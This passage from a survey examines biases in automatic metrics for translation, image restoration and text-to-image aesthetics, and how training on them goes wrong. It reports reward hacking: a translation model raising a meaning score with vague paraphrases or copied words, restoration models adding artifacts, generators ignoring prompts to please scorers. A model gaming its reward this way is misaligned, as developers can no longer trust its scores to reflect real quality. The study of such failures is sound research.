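| AutoMQM, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% (37.5–65.3) | 51.4% (43.5–60.9) |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 49.9% (42.4–54.9) | 48.9% (42.5–56.0) |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% (35.3–43.9) | 42.2% (34.6–50.0) |

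The three trained metrics slightly prefer shorter text. Across all pairs, they chose the shorter version 53 to 55% of the time, and chance alone would rarely move an unbiased metric more than about 2 points from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a stronger preference, but for longer text, as in Soumik's chat test. Llama and Qwen look neutral, but their figures cover only 731 and 940 pairs because the scoring program couldn't read many of their replies.

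The preference also varies with the language and the direction of translation. MetricX-24 favored the shorter version in 47.3% of English-to-German pairs and 63.2% of German-to-English pairs. Each figure comes from fewer than 110 pairs, so a 10-point difference from 50% could be noise.

CometKiwi's 75.7% for Japanese into English is too large for that. Its preference for the shorter version there also grew with the difference in length, from 61% when the longer version had up to 20 extra tokens to 86% when it had 20 to 40. For translations from Korean, the rate rose from 55% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between the metrics' preferences and how many words a language naturally needs.

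A metric that prefers concise wording can still penalize missing content. Kocmi and colleagues cut human translations short and scored them with CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi. The average score fell from 0.55 for the full translation to 0.45 without the last quarter and 0.38 without the last half. An incomplete translation would therefore usually lose more from the omission than it gained from being short.

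### Too few long, flawless examples

Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX-24's penalty for long passages to the human ratings it was trained on. A long passage has more places for an error, so few of the long examples have a perfect score. If each segment independently had an 80% chance of being flawless, a five-segment passage would be flawless 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time and a ten-segment passage only 11%. A network trained on such examples can learn that length predicts errors.

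That is a sensible guess for a typical translation, but it becomes a bias when the translation is better than usual and the metric can't detect this from the text. The length bias of chat reward models has a different cause, since they are trained on pairs where the preferred answer is more often the longer one.

Zhang and colleagues compared three sizes of MetricX-24 on the pairs of equal translations. For translations from English, the preference for shorter text rose with model size, from 51.6% for the smallest to 53.8% for the middle one and 54.7% for the largest. All three were trained on the same data, and greater capacity doesn't supply the examples missing from that data. This comparison is only indirect evidence about the penalty for longer passages, because the paired translations differed in wording, not in the amount of source text.

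In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues divided each human error total by the length of the text and trained a version of MetricX to predict this error density. In the human ratings, the density hardly varies with length, so length no longer helps the network predict its target. They scored new translations by multiplying the predicted density by the length, which converts it back to an error total.

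Training the network to predict error density, then multiplying by length, made the scores fall less as passages grew beyond three segments. Scores could still fall with length, because if the network predicts even a small density for flawless text, the predicted error total grows as the text does. The new version's rankings of translation systems agreed with human ratings about as well as the old one's, scoring 87.8 against 86.9 on single sentences and 84.7 against 85.9 on passages of up to 2,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report the improvement for growing passages but not for equally good translations of the same passage, so it is unclear whether density training also removes the preference for concise wording.

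### Choosing translations by their scores

These biases matter most when a metric is used to select translations. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 candidate translations of each text, and one was selected using a metric. For quality estimation metrics, this was the candidate with the highest score. For metrics that need a reference, the other candidates served as references, and the candidate closest to them on average was selected, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 text segments for each of six language pairs.

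Choosing translations with the quality estimation version of MetricX cut the average penalty it predicted from 1.16 to 0.35, and scores from several other neural metrics also improved. But human raters generally found translations selected by a single metric no better than the model's default output, and sometimes significantly worse, as when MetricX chose translations from English into Malayalam.

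The chosen translations were often more fluent but less accurate. In one Chinese text, a seller says that an order has not shipped yet and will go out in the afternoon. Two of the metrics that used other candidates as references chose a fluent English sentence in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

Averaging each candidate's rank across several metrics worked better, and human raters scored the translations from one such combination significantly higher than those from the default. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that a bad translation is less likely to score well on several metrics at once if the metrics have different biases. Only one person rated each translation. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of length, so it shows the harm from metric bias in general.

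Metrics can also select training data for translation models. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translations chosen from 10 million, either at random or by a metric. From English into Chinese, the copy trained on CometKiwi's choices scored higher than the copy trained on a random selection on all nine metrics, including simple counts of shared words (26.2 against 21.7 on BLEU). Filtering seems to help, but each metric also favoured the model whose data it had chosen, and without human ratings it is hard to say which filter was best. When the candidates come from different sources, a filter that penalises long passages could also leave too few of them in the training data.

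### Training on metric scores

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes models trained on several rewards at once: two quality estimation metrics (MetricX-24 and an AutoMQM judge), a count of character sequences shared with a reference, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the average MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09, with improvements in all 55 language pairs.

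Professional translators checked ten language pairs on a different test set and found clear gains in seven. The two pairs into German scored about the same as before, although the MetricX error score for English into German had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19. Japanese into English got worse, from 11.6 error points to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names. Before this training, the models had also been trained on new example translations, many of them selected using MetricX, so the rewards don't account for all of these changes.

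Human raters also confirmed improvements from Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* that trains on a quality estimation model's preferences. Training on a biased metric can therefore still improve translations, but the metric doesn't reliably measure how much they improve.

The WMT25 competition gives the clearest example of a gap between automatic scores and human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained with GRPO on scores from xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge, ranked first automatically for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. In Kocmi and colleagues' human ratings, it was in the top group for only three pairs (English into Italian, English into Korean and Czech into Ukrainian), while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, second only to Gemini when translating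 into Russian and Czech.

The system's most surprising failure was in English into Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first on automatic metrics but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Quality estimation metrics usually can't detect this mistake because they don't receive the name of the target language.

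Before the human results were ready, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Kocmi (2026) then announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system in the 2026 competition, rather than using automatic metrics to select which systems they rate.

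Developers have also changed the reward itself. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model learned to raise a score for similarity of meaning by writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. The fix was to combine COMET with BLEU, which requires overlap with a reference. *Mending the Holes* (2026) adds two checks to a quality estimation reward: whether the output is in the right language, and whether its words correspond to words in the source. The word check could make it harder for a model to raise its score by omitting content, but it could also penalise a good translation that departs from the original wording.

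## Image quality metrics applied to enlarged and edited images

Full-reference metrics that measure pixel error favour smooth images. No-reference metrics more often overrate sharpened, noisy or invented texture, although a few seem to reward smoothness.

Much of the evidence comes from super-resolution, the task of turning a small image into a larger one. Shrinking a photograph discards fine detail, and many different large images shrink to the same small one. An enlarging program therefore has to guess the missing detail.

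### Why pixel error favours blur

Suppose a small image contains a grey pixel with a brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. It came from two neighbouring pixels, one dark (50) and one light (150), but the small image doesn't show which was on the left, so both orders are equally likely. The usual measure of error is mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference in brightness averaged over the pixels.

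| Program's output | MSE if the original was 50, 150 | MSE if the original was 150, 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 150 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 150, 50 | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 100, 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The flat grey output has half the average squared error (MSE) of the sharp ones, even though it is the only one that can't be right. PSNR converts this error to decibels with the formula 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE), so a higher score means less error. In an image with thousands of such pairs, a program that guessed the order of each pair would get about half of them right and score 11.1 dB, while a program that painted every pair grey would score 14.2 dB.

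The same holds for any number of possible textures. If X is the true brightness of a pixel, given what the small image shows, and g is the program's output, the expected squared error is

Var(X) + (g − E[X])².

The expected squared error is lowest when g is the average of all the plausible values, and the average of many plausible textures is a blur. A program that picks one plausible texture at random has an expected squared error of 2 · Var(X), twice the minimum, which lowers its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by 3 decibels no matter how realistic the texture looks.

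SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. It penalises the grey output for its lack of contrast, but it also penalises a sharp output whose pattern is in the wrong place. In the two-pixel example, all three outputs have an average SSIM close to zero, so a program gains almost nothing by making a sharp guess.

*CDI* (2025) measured the effect by blurring the output of several restoration programs. A moderate blur improved scores on PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS. The last two are full-reference metrics that compare features extracted by a neural network and should be closer to human perception. The programs had invented fine details that differed from the real ones, and blurring removed them.

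Deliberately added texture also worsens some scores. *Deep Analog* (2026), which imitates the look of photographic film, found that PSNR fell as it added grain and a soft glow around highlights. LPIPS also got worse with grain, while SSIM stayed near 0.923.

Smoothing reduces pixel error only until the image is as smooth as the average of the plausible textures. Beyond that point, more smoothing increases the error. In a medical imaging example in *QICOM* (2026), stronger smoothing raised both SSIM and MSE, so anyone choosing by SSIM alone would have picked the version with the larger pixel error.

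### What viewers preferred

Two large studies compared metrics with human opinions of enlarged images. Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, collected ratings for 312 originals and the output of seven enlarging programs for each, 2,496 images in total. At least 15 people judged each pair of images of the same scene.

Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected more than 205,000 ratings of 14,000 enlarged images for *DISRQAD*. Ten diffusion programs, which use image generators to fill in detail, produced 10,000 of the images, and four older kinds of program produced the other 4,000. Raters saw one image at a time, without the original, and rated it on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent".

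The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings. The figures from Su and colleagues are the lowest and highest across four test collections.

| Metric | Type | Su and colleagues | Kukuzei and colleagues, older programs | Kukuzei and colleagues, diffusion programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | full-reference | −0.36 to −0.08 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| SSIM | full-reference | −0.35 to −0.22 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
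| DISTS | full-reference | −0.10 to 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| NIQE | no-reference | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| CLIP-IQA | no-reference | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| MANIQA | no-reference | 0.19 to 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

In the first study, SSIM tended to reverse the viewers' ranking of the seven programs. It ranked their favourite first only 2 to 6% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. CLIP-IQA, which does not use the original image, ranked it first 29 to 58% of the time.

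In the second study, nearly all metrics did much worse on diffusion programs. The median correlation over 51 metrics was 0.65 for the older programs and 0.27 for the diffusion programs. The correlations for NIQE and two related metrics, PI and IL-NIQE, fell below zero. Q-Align had the highest correlation of any standard metric on the older programs (0.81) but reached only 0.42 on the diffusion programs. Part of the drop may be because good images are harder to rank. Su and colleagues point out that the best current programs often differ only subtly.

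### Why PSNR looks bad in one study and fair in the other

Su and colleagues calculated a correlation among the different versions of each scene and averaged the results over scenes. Kukuzei and colleagues pooled images of many scenes into one ranking. The choice can change the sign of the result, as this invented example shows.

| Scene | Version | PSNR | Viewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | blurred | 34 | 4.0 |
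| Sky | medium | 33 | 4.2 |
| Sky | detailed | 32 | 4.4 |
| Grass | blurred | 24 | 2.4 |
| Grass | medium | 23 | 2.6 |
| Grass | detailed | 22 | 2.8 |

Within each scene, PSNR ranks the versions in exactly the reverse order of how good they look, a correlation of −1. Across all six images the correlation is +0.54, because sky is easy to enlarge, so every version of it is close to the original and looks good.

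Real data show the same effect. On SRIQA-Bench, another collection of rated enlargements, Su and colleagues found that PSNR had a correlation of −0.35 within scenes and +0.08 over the pooled images. Kukuzei and colleagues' data hint at it too. For diffusion programs, PSNR's correlation was 0.26 overall, but only 0.20 among images enlarged two times and 0.15 among those enlarged four times. Images enlarged by the smaller factor are presumably both closer to the original and better looking, which would raise the overall figure.

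The mix of programs also matters. Su and colleagues ranked older and diffusion programs together, while Kukuzei and colleagues calculated separate correlations for each group. *OARS* (2026) gives figures for SRIQA-Bench that suggest how large the effect is. PSNR was right about which of two images was better 80.7% of the time when both came from conventional programs, which are trained to minimise error, and 41.7% when both came from generative ones. Its accuracy over all pairs was only 34.7%, so it apparently did worst on pairs of one conventional and one generative image. In those pairs, one image is likely to be smoother and the other more detailed.

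Developers comparing programs need the within-scene correlation. SSIM did well by this measure on two collections that predate diffusion programs, where Su and colleagues found correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Those earlier programs differed mainly in how badly they blurred or distorted the image, so the version closest to the original usually looked best.

### Sharpening and noise

A metric that has no original image for comparison can't penalise a texture for being in the wrong place. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) found that many learned no-reference metrics strongly favour fine detail of any kind. Over-sharpened images often scored higher even though they looked unnatural, and simple processing tricks could raise a score.

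NIQE isn't trained on human ratings, but it can still score a damaged photograph better than a clean one. Suppose it measured only fine variation in brightness, and clean photographs averaged 10 units with a standard deviation of 2. A clean photograph of fog might have 6 units, which is 2 standard deviations below the average. Noise that raised this to 9 units would bring it within 0.5 standard deviations of the average, so the noisy photograph would get the better score.

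*Banana100* (Tang, Arunshankar et al., 2026) reports many errors of this kind. The researchers asked Nano Banana Pro, Google's image editor, for an exact copy of an image, then for an exact copy of that copy, and so on. Small flaws built up, and the noise was obvious after 5 to 10 rounds. The researchers did this with 12 images and compared the scores of the 5th, 10th and 20th copies with those of the first.

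Of 23 no-reference metrics, 21 gave some degraded copies better scores than cleaner ones. In one case, the BRISQUE score, where lower is better, fell from 34.1 for the clean image to −9.8 after 20 copies. BRISQUE scores also depend heavily on what an image shows, since those of the clean starting images ranged from −3.2 to 41.1.

Two recent metrics built on large vision-language models, VisualQuality-R1 and RALI, detected the damage every time. Q-Align is also built on such a model but was among the 21 metrics that failed. Tang and colleagues collected no human ratings and assumed the damage was obvious, which is reasonable for the 20th copy but less certain for the 5th.

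*Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma, 2026) repeated the copying test with 20 underwater photographs. After 50 copies the noise had grown 2.5 times, but only 22 of 73 scores were below their starting value at every checkpoint. The score from UCIQE, a widely used formula based on colour and contrast, rose.

The same study compared metrics with human judgements. Twenty raters made 1,920 choices between unprocessed photographs and edited versions. One edit increased colour saturation, sharpness and local contrast. When most raters preferred the unprocessed photograph, UCIQE still scored the edited version higher 91% of the time. In 95% of scenes in one published dataset, a single moderate version of the saturation, sharpness and contrast edit scored higher on UCIQE than the enhancement people had rated best.

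No metric agreed well with people on all five of the study's sets of human judgements. Q-Align's lowest score across the five sets was higher than any other metric's lowest, but it was only 0.23 on Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. Two raters in the new study typically agreed at 0.41. Metrics trained on underwater ratings scored 0.60 to 0.92 on their own training data but at most 0.31 on data from other laboratories, so much of what they had learned was specific to one collection.

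Some metrics also respond to changes that people would hardly notice. Singh and colleagues altered each pixel of an unprocessed photograph by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, choosing the changes to raise a metric's score. In every scene, each of the five metrics they attacked rated the altered photograph above the enhancement people preferred.

### No-reference metrics that may favour smoothness

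The evidence for the opposite bias is thinner. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (Cho, Ferradans and colleagues, 2026) used simulated camera software to denoise and process 20 exposures of each scene, with different amounts of sensor noise. The researchers compared each metric's ranking of the results with the ranking by PSNR. MANIQA did best among the existing no-reference metrics, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlations for MUSIQ (0.04) and NIQE (−0.02) were close to zero, while DBCNN (−0.27) and CONTRIQUE (−0.55) tended to give higher scores to images with larger errors.

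Denoising a noisier exposure usually removes more detail, so CONTRIQUE may have scored smoother images higher. It may also have scored images with leftover noise higher, and the correlations can't distinguish the two. PSNR is a more reasonable standard here than in super-resolution, because denoising removes noise from a known scene instead of inventing texture, but it still doesn't measure human opinion.

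Image generators can also be used as judges. A generator's prediction error measures how well it predicts an image, just as perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, found that removing the shadows from a scene could lower this error because the image was simpler, even though the scene became less natural.

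Fukiage also turned the eyes and mouth upside down in photographs of faces, which looks grotesque but leaves the fine texture almost unchanged. People rated how natural each image looked. The typical correlation between their ratings and five no-reference metrics, including NIQE and MUSIQ, was 0.09. Generators did much better, with a correlation of 0.84 for the best one, when Fukiage compared their error on the altered face with their error on the original, which cancels out the effect of simplicity.

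The usual metrics are also unreliable for faces in other ways. *WaveFace* (2024) reports that NIQE and NRQM gave some restored faces better scores than the real photographs. For retouching, *BeautyGRPO* (2026) chose NIQE, NIMA and MUSIQ as better approximations of human judgement than full-reference metrics. It is still unclear whether these three metrics favour artificially smooth skin.

### Invented detail

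An enlarged image can look excellent but misrepresent the original. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows an enlargement that turned a building into a rock formation but had a higher PSNR than a more faithful version. In another example, MUSIQ gave a higher score to an image in which the texture of knitted fabric had changed.

In one study, 200 people compared 540 enlarged images with the originals and rated how much the enlarging program had changed or invented, ignoring differences in sharpness or noise. No existing quality or similarity metric correlated closely with these ratings. The highest rank correlation was 0.28, for a measure of similarity in overall content. The correlation was 0.16 for PSNR and −0.01 for MUSIQ.

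Their own method, VHA, uses a vision-language model to check the content piece by piece:

1. The model lists things visible in the original, such as a word on a sign or the texture of a wall, and writes a question and a short answer about each.
2. It calculates how probable each answer is when it looks at the original and when it looks at the enlargement. A fall in probability suggests that the program lost or changed that detail.
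3. It repeats the process with questions about the enlargement, to catch details that are missing from the original.

VHA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.62, compared with 0.50 when the same model simply rated each pair of images from 1 to 5. VHA needs the original image, so it is useful for testing programs but can't check an enlargement whose original is lost.

The next table gives averages for a standard set of photographs. Bicubic enlargement uses a simple formula to blend neighbouring pixels, and the other three methods are generative programs.

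| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | VHA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 25.48 | 25.8 | 0.99 |
| StableSR | 23.08 | 65.0 | 1.44 |
| SeeSR | 23.86 | 69.5 | 1.34 |
| VOSR | 23.77 | 70.0 | 1.02 |

Bicubic enlargement adds almost no invented detail and has the best PSNR and VHA scores, but its output is blurry and gets by far the worst MUSIQ score. A developer who chose by MUSIQ would prefer any of the generative programs, even though MUSIQ doesn't measure what they made up. Choosing by PSNR would select the blurry bicubic output. VOSR has the highest MUSIQ score and a VHA score close to that of bicubic enlargement, so sharp output doesn't have to contain much more invented detail.

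### Restoration models trained on image metrics

Researchers have trained image-enlarging models directly on no-reference metrics since at least 2020, when *Image Super-Resolution using Explicit Perceptual Loss* used NIQE and a learned metric. *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?* (Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues, 2024) took three video-enlarging models already trained to minimise pixel error and trained them further, adding a small reward from one of seven no-reference metrics.

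Training on a metric usually raised the score on that metric, by 83% in HyperIQA's case. But training on DBCNN, NIMA, MDTVSFA or MANIQA covered parts of the image with coloured dots, and training on HyperIQA blurred it. HyperIQA is the clearest case of a no-reference metric whose use led to smoother images.

PSNR and SSIM hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. LPIPS and PieAPP, two learned full-reference metrics, got worse by as much as 111%. When Kashkarov and colleagues added LPIPS to the training objective, most of the artifacts faded, although those from NIMA remained. They concluded that the gains in score did not justify the artifacts, and left a comparison by human viewers for later work.

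Reports on newer restoration models disagree about using quality metrics as rewards. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward* (2025) found them effective at moving a model's output closer to high-quality images. *FinPercep-RM* (2025) found reward hacking, and traced it to metrics that give the whole image a single score and miss small local flaws. Both findings could be true if training improves most of an image but leaves or adds artifacts in a few places. *FinPercep-RM* proposes a reward model that learns from subtle distortions, and introduces it gradually because using it from the start made training unstable.

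Other researchers combine a quality metric with a check against the original image, which is available during training. Ryou and colleagues trained VOSR further on MUSIQ and a fast approximation of VHA. Its MUSIQ score rose from 70.0 to 71.0, its VHA improved from 1.02 to 0.95, and its PSNR rose from 23.77 to 24.29. The reward included MUSIQ and the approximation of VHA, so those two scores were bound to improve somewhat, but it did not include PSNR.

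Su and colleagues built a metric, RQI, that compares an output with the original without assuming that the original is perfect. It is trained to predict the difference in human ratings between two differently damaged versions of the same scene, so an output can score above its reference. Within scenes, RQI's correlation with viewers' ratings was 0.50 to 0.74. When the researchers added it to the training of SeeSR, PSNR on one test set rose from 22.96 to 23.39, and a learned quality score, DeQA, rose from 4.11 to 4.15. For another program, PiSA-SR, DeQA rose from 4.09 to 4.15 but PSNR fell from 23.84 to 23.53. That fall is weak evidence of harm because PSNR tracks viewers' preferences poorly among such programs. Only new human ratings could show whether the images improved.

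## Aesthetic scores in text-to-image training

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt, so there is no original to compare the picture with. Developers instead rely on scorers that predict which pictures people will like. These scorers tend to give higher scores to bright, polished images and attractive faces, and some do so even when the prompt describes something else. Training a model on these scores can make its pictures more alike and less faithful to the prompt.

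### How the scorers work

Most of these scorers start from CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. The two lists are similar if the text fits the image.

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022, predicts a rating from 1 to 10 using only the list of numbers that CLIP produces for the image. PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward are reward models for images, trained on human preferences between images for the same prompt. PickScore and HPS are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, while ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model that relates images to text.

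Their raters had different instructions, which Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) compare in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*.

| Scorer | Starts from | What people did | Uses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | CLIP | Rated single images | No |
| PickScore | CLIP | Clicked the image they personally preferred of two | Yes |
| HPS | CLIP | Ranked four images by personal appeal, match with the prompt and quality | Yes |
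| ImageReward | BLIP | Ranked four images by match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | Yes |

Developers use aesthetic scores to filter training images, to compare finished models and to train models by reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of the reinforcement learning methods. DDPO, an early one, uses the LAION score as its reward. DanceGRPO combines HPS with CLIP, and Flow-GRPO combines PickScore with a test of whether the right objects appear.

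Some methods replace the trial and error of reinforcement learning with a direct calculation. Because the scorer is a neural network, a program can calculate how each small change to an image would affect the score, then adjust the generator to raise it. A team cited by Hong and colleagues suspects that this direct access to the scorer makes it easier to exploit.

### What the LAION predictor rates highly

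Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the history of the LAION predictor and tested it in *The Algorithmic Gaze*. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone, and chose its design and the mix of training data largely by looking at the results. The ratings came from three collections:

- 255,530 images from an English-language photography contest website
- 146,372 AI-generated images, for which the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings
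- 26,730 images from the web, rated by 18 volunteers

Contest voters judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned the average vote as if it were a general rating, so it may have learned to give lower scores to unpleasant subjects. Averaging also hides disagreement, which was greatest for unconventional photographs.

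LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion captioned images with scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its Stable Diffusion model on this collection. Only about 625,000 of the images score 6.5 or more, and researchers often use these as a source of high-quality pictures.

Images whose captions mention women reach an aesthetic score of 6.5 more often than chance would predict, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people do so less often. This comparison doesn't control for other differences between the images. Captions that mention women may accompany more professional portraits, for example, so the predictor could be responding to the lighting.

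Its preferences in art are easier to see. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, most of them by nineteenth- and twentieth-century artists.

| Works | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 3.8% |
| Illustrations | 0.6% |
| Abstract paintings | 0% |

For Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 of 214 works received an aesthetic score of 6.5 or more. For Pablo Picasso it was 1 of 762, and for Salvador Dalí it was none of 479.

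Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 received an aesthetic score of 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections, but none of its 30,011 Greek and Roman items scored that high either. Many of these collections consist mainly of objects, so the predictor's preference for flat, realistic pictures could explain part of the gap between cultures.

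The image developer Krea described a similar bias in a July 2025 post about FLUX.1 Krea, a model it built to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. According to the passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea found the LAION predictor strongly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, very soft textures and bright images. The passage gives no measurements, and Krea has a commercial interest in the problem. The caption counts support its claim about women, but Taylor and colleagues didn't measure softness or brightness.

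In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues consider aesthetic scorers useful for removing bad images but not for choosing good ones. They say quality filters can reject a photograph for deliberate motion blur. For their own model, they use quality scores only to discard extremely poor images.

A small bias in an aesthetic score hardly matters when a developer filters loosely, but it becomes obvious when the filter is strict. Suppose that scores and brightness both follow bell curves, with a correlation of only 0.2. Discarding the lowest-scoring 5% of images raises the average score by about 0.11 standard deviations and average brightness by 0.2 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02. Keeping only the highest-scoring 1 in 2,000, roughly the share of the LAION collection that reaches 6.5, raises the average score by about 3.6 standard deviations and average brightness by 0.7.

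### Prompts that ask for an unattractive picture

An artist may want a blurred, gloomy or badly composed picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models can recognise such a picture when the prompt asks for it. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each requested two to four features that raters usually mark down, such as dim lighting or distorted details. Several generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite.

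Each scorer received the rewritten prompt and both pictures. The right choice was the picture that a large vision-language model judged to follow the prompt better. The model's judgments agreed well with human ones (Cohen's κ = 0.80).

| Scorer | Right picture chosen |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
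| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Only HPSv3 chose the less faithful picture more often than the faithful one. PickScore was right most of the time, so preference models do not in general reject what the user asked for. But all the preference models did worse than BLIP and CLIP, which several of them were built from. The prompts were evidently not too hard to understand, and training on human preferences seems to have made the scorers worse at this task.

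A more controlled test changed only a person's expression. The researchers generated a picture of a happy person, then used Nano Banana to change the expression to anger, fear or sadness. Each scorer had to score the edited picture higher than the original when the prompt described the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
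| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

ImageReward was near chance on anger (55%) and fear (49%). HPSv3 usually scored a happy face higher than the angry face specified in the prompt. A generator trained on such scores would get higher rewards by ignoring the emotion.

Some trained generators behave this way. DanceFlux is a version of Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. It drew happy faces on request but failed on most negative emotions, whereas FLUX.1 Krea followed those prompts much better. FLUX.1 Krea also started from a less heavily tuned version of Flux, so its developers' taste may not be the reason it did better.

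The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were milder. After training on PickScore, the pictures it was asked to make unattractive looked more conventional, and their average HPSv3 score for the ordinary caption rose from 6.5 to 10.7. But the rewritten prompt produced the better match about as often as before. That measure counts even a slight advantage as a success, so a picture could pass with only a little of the requested gloom.

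### Attractive faces

A reward model could favour attractive faces because its raters did, or because it learned the preference some other way. Mannering and colleagues tested people and models separately.

In the human test, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs, and the analysis compared only those two. Neither contained generator errors, so a preference between them could hardly reflect how well a generator had worked. Participants also rated how attractive each face was.

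Participants tended to give a higher rank to the real face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). Real photographs can differ in focus or lighting, which the study assumed to be comparable. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have rated a face higher because they had already favoured it.

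The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. When they matched less attractive real faces against more attractive AI-generated ones, the AI faces led by 124 points. A lead of D points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so the AI faces would win about 67% of comparisons. In the reverse pairing, the real faces led by only 12 points, a predicted win rate of about 52%. However, the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that pairing, at 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with 34 in the first.

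To test the reward models, the researchers used an image editor to change one facial attribute at a time in 100 photographs, covering 40 attributes, and measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of the edit. The correlation with attractiveness was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. No other attribute correlated more strongly with any of these four scores. ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness was 0.30, lower than its correlations with three other attributes.

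CLIP and the LAION predictor served as controls because neither was trained on choices between generated images. Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most closely linked to either score. Many of the affected models started from CLIP, so their preference for attractiveness probably came from the human choices they were trained on. The LAION predictor is a less clean control than CLIP because it was trained on ratings.

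Edits that make a face more attractive might also contain fewer errors, which could explain their higher scores. The researchers tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which its training data had included, and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with human attractiveness labels in each of two collections. Editing errors therefore can't fully explain the result for HPSv3, but they might for the other models.

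ImageReward's weaker bias fits the human result, since its raters had instructions to judge fidelity, not personal taste. The models also differ in other ways, so the wording of those instructions may not be the cause.

Using the scores changes what a generator draws. After Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, the faces it drew became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also tested generators without retraining them, by adjusting the random noise from which each picture starts to raise its HPSv2.1 score. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", this raised the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87, as rated by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as an input, so raising the score should have made the pictures match the prompt more closely, but the faces became nearly the opposite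 of the description.

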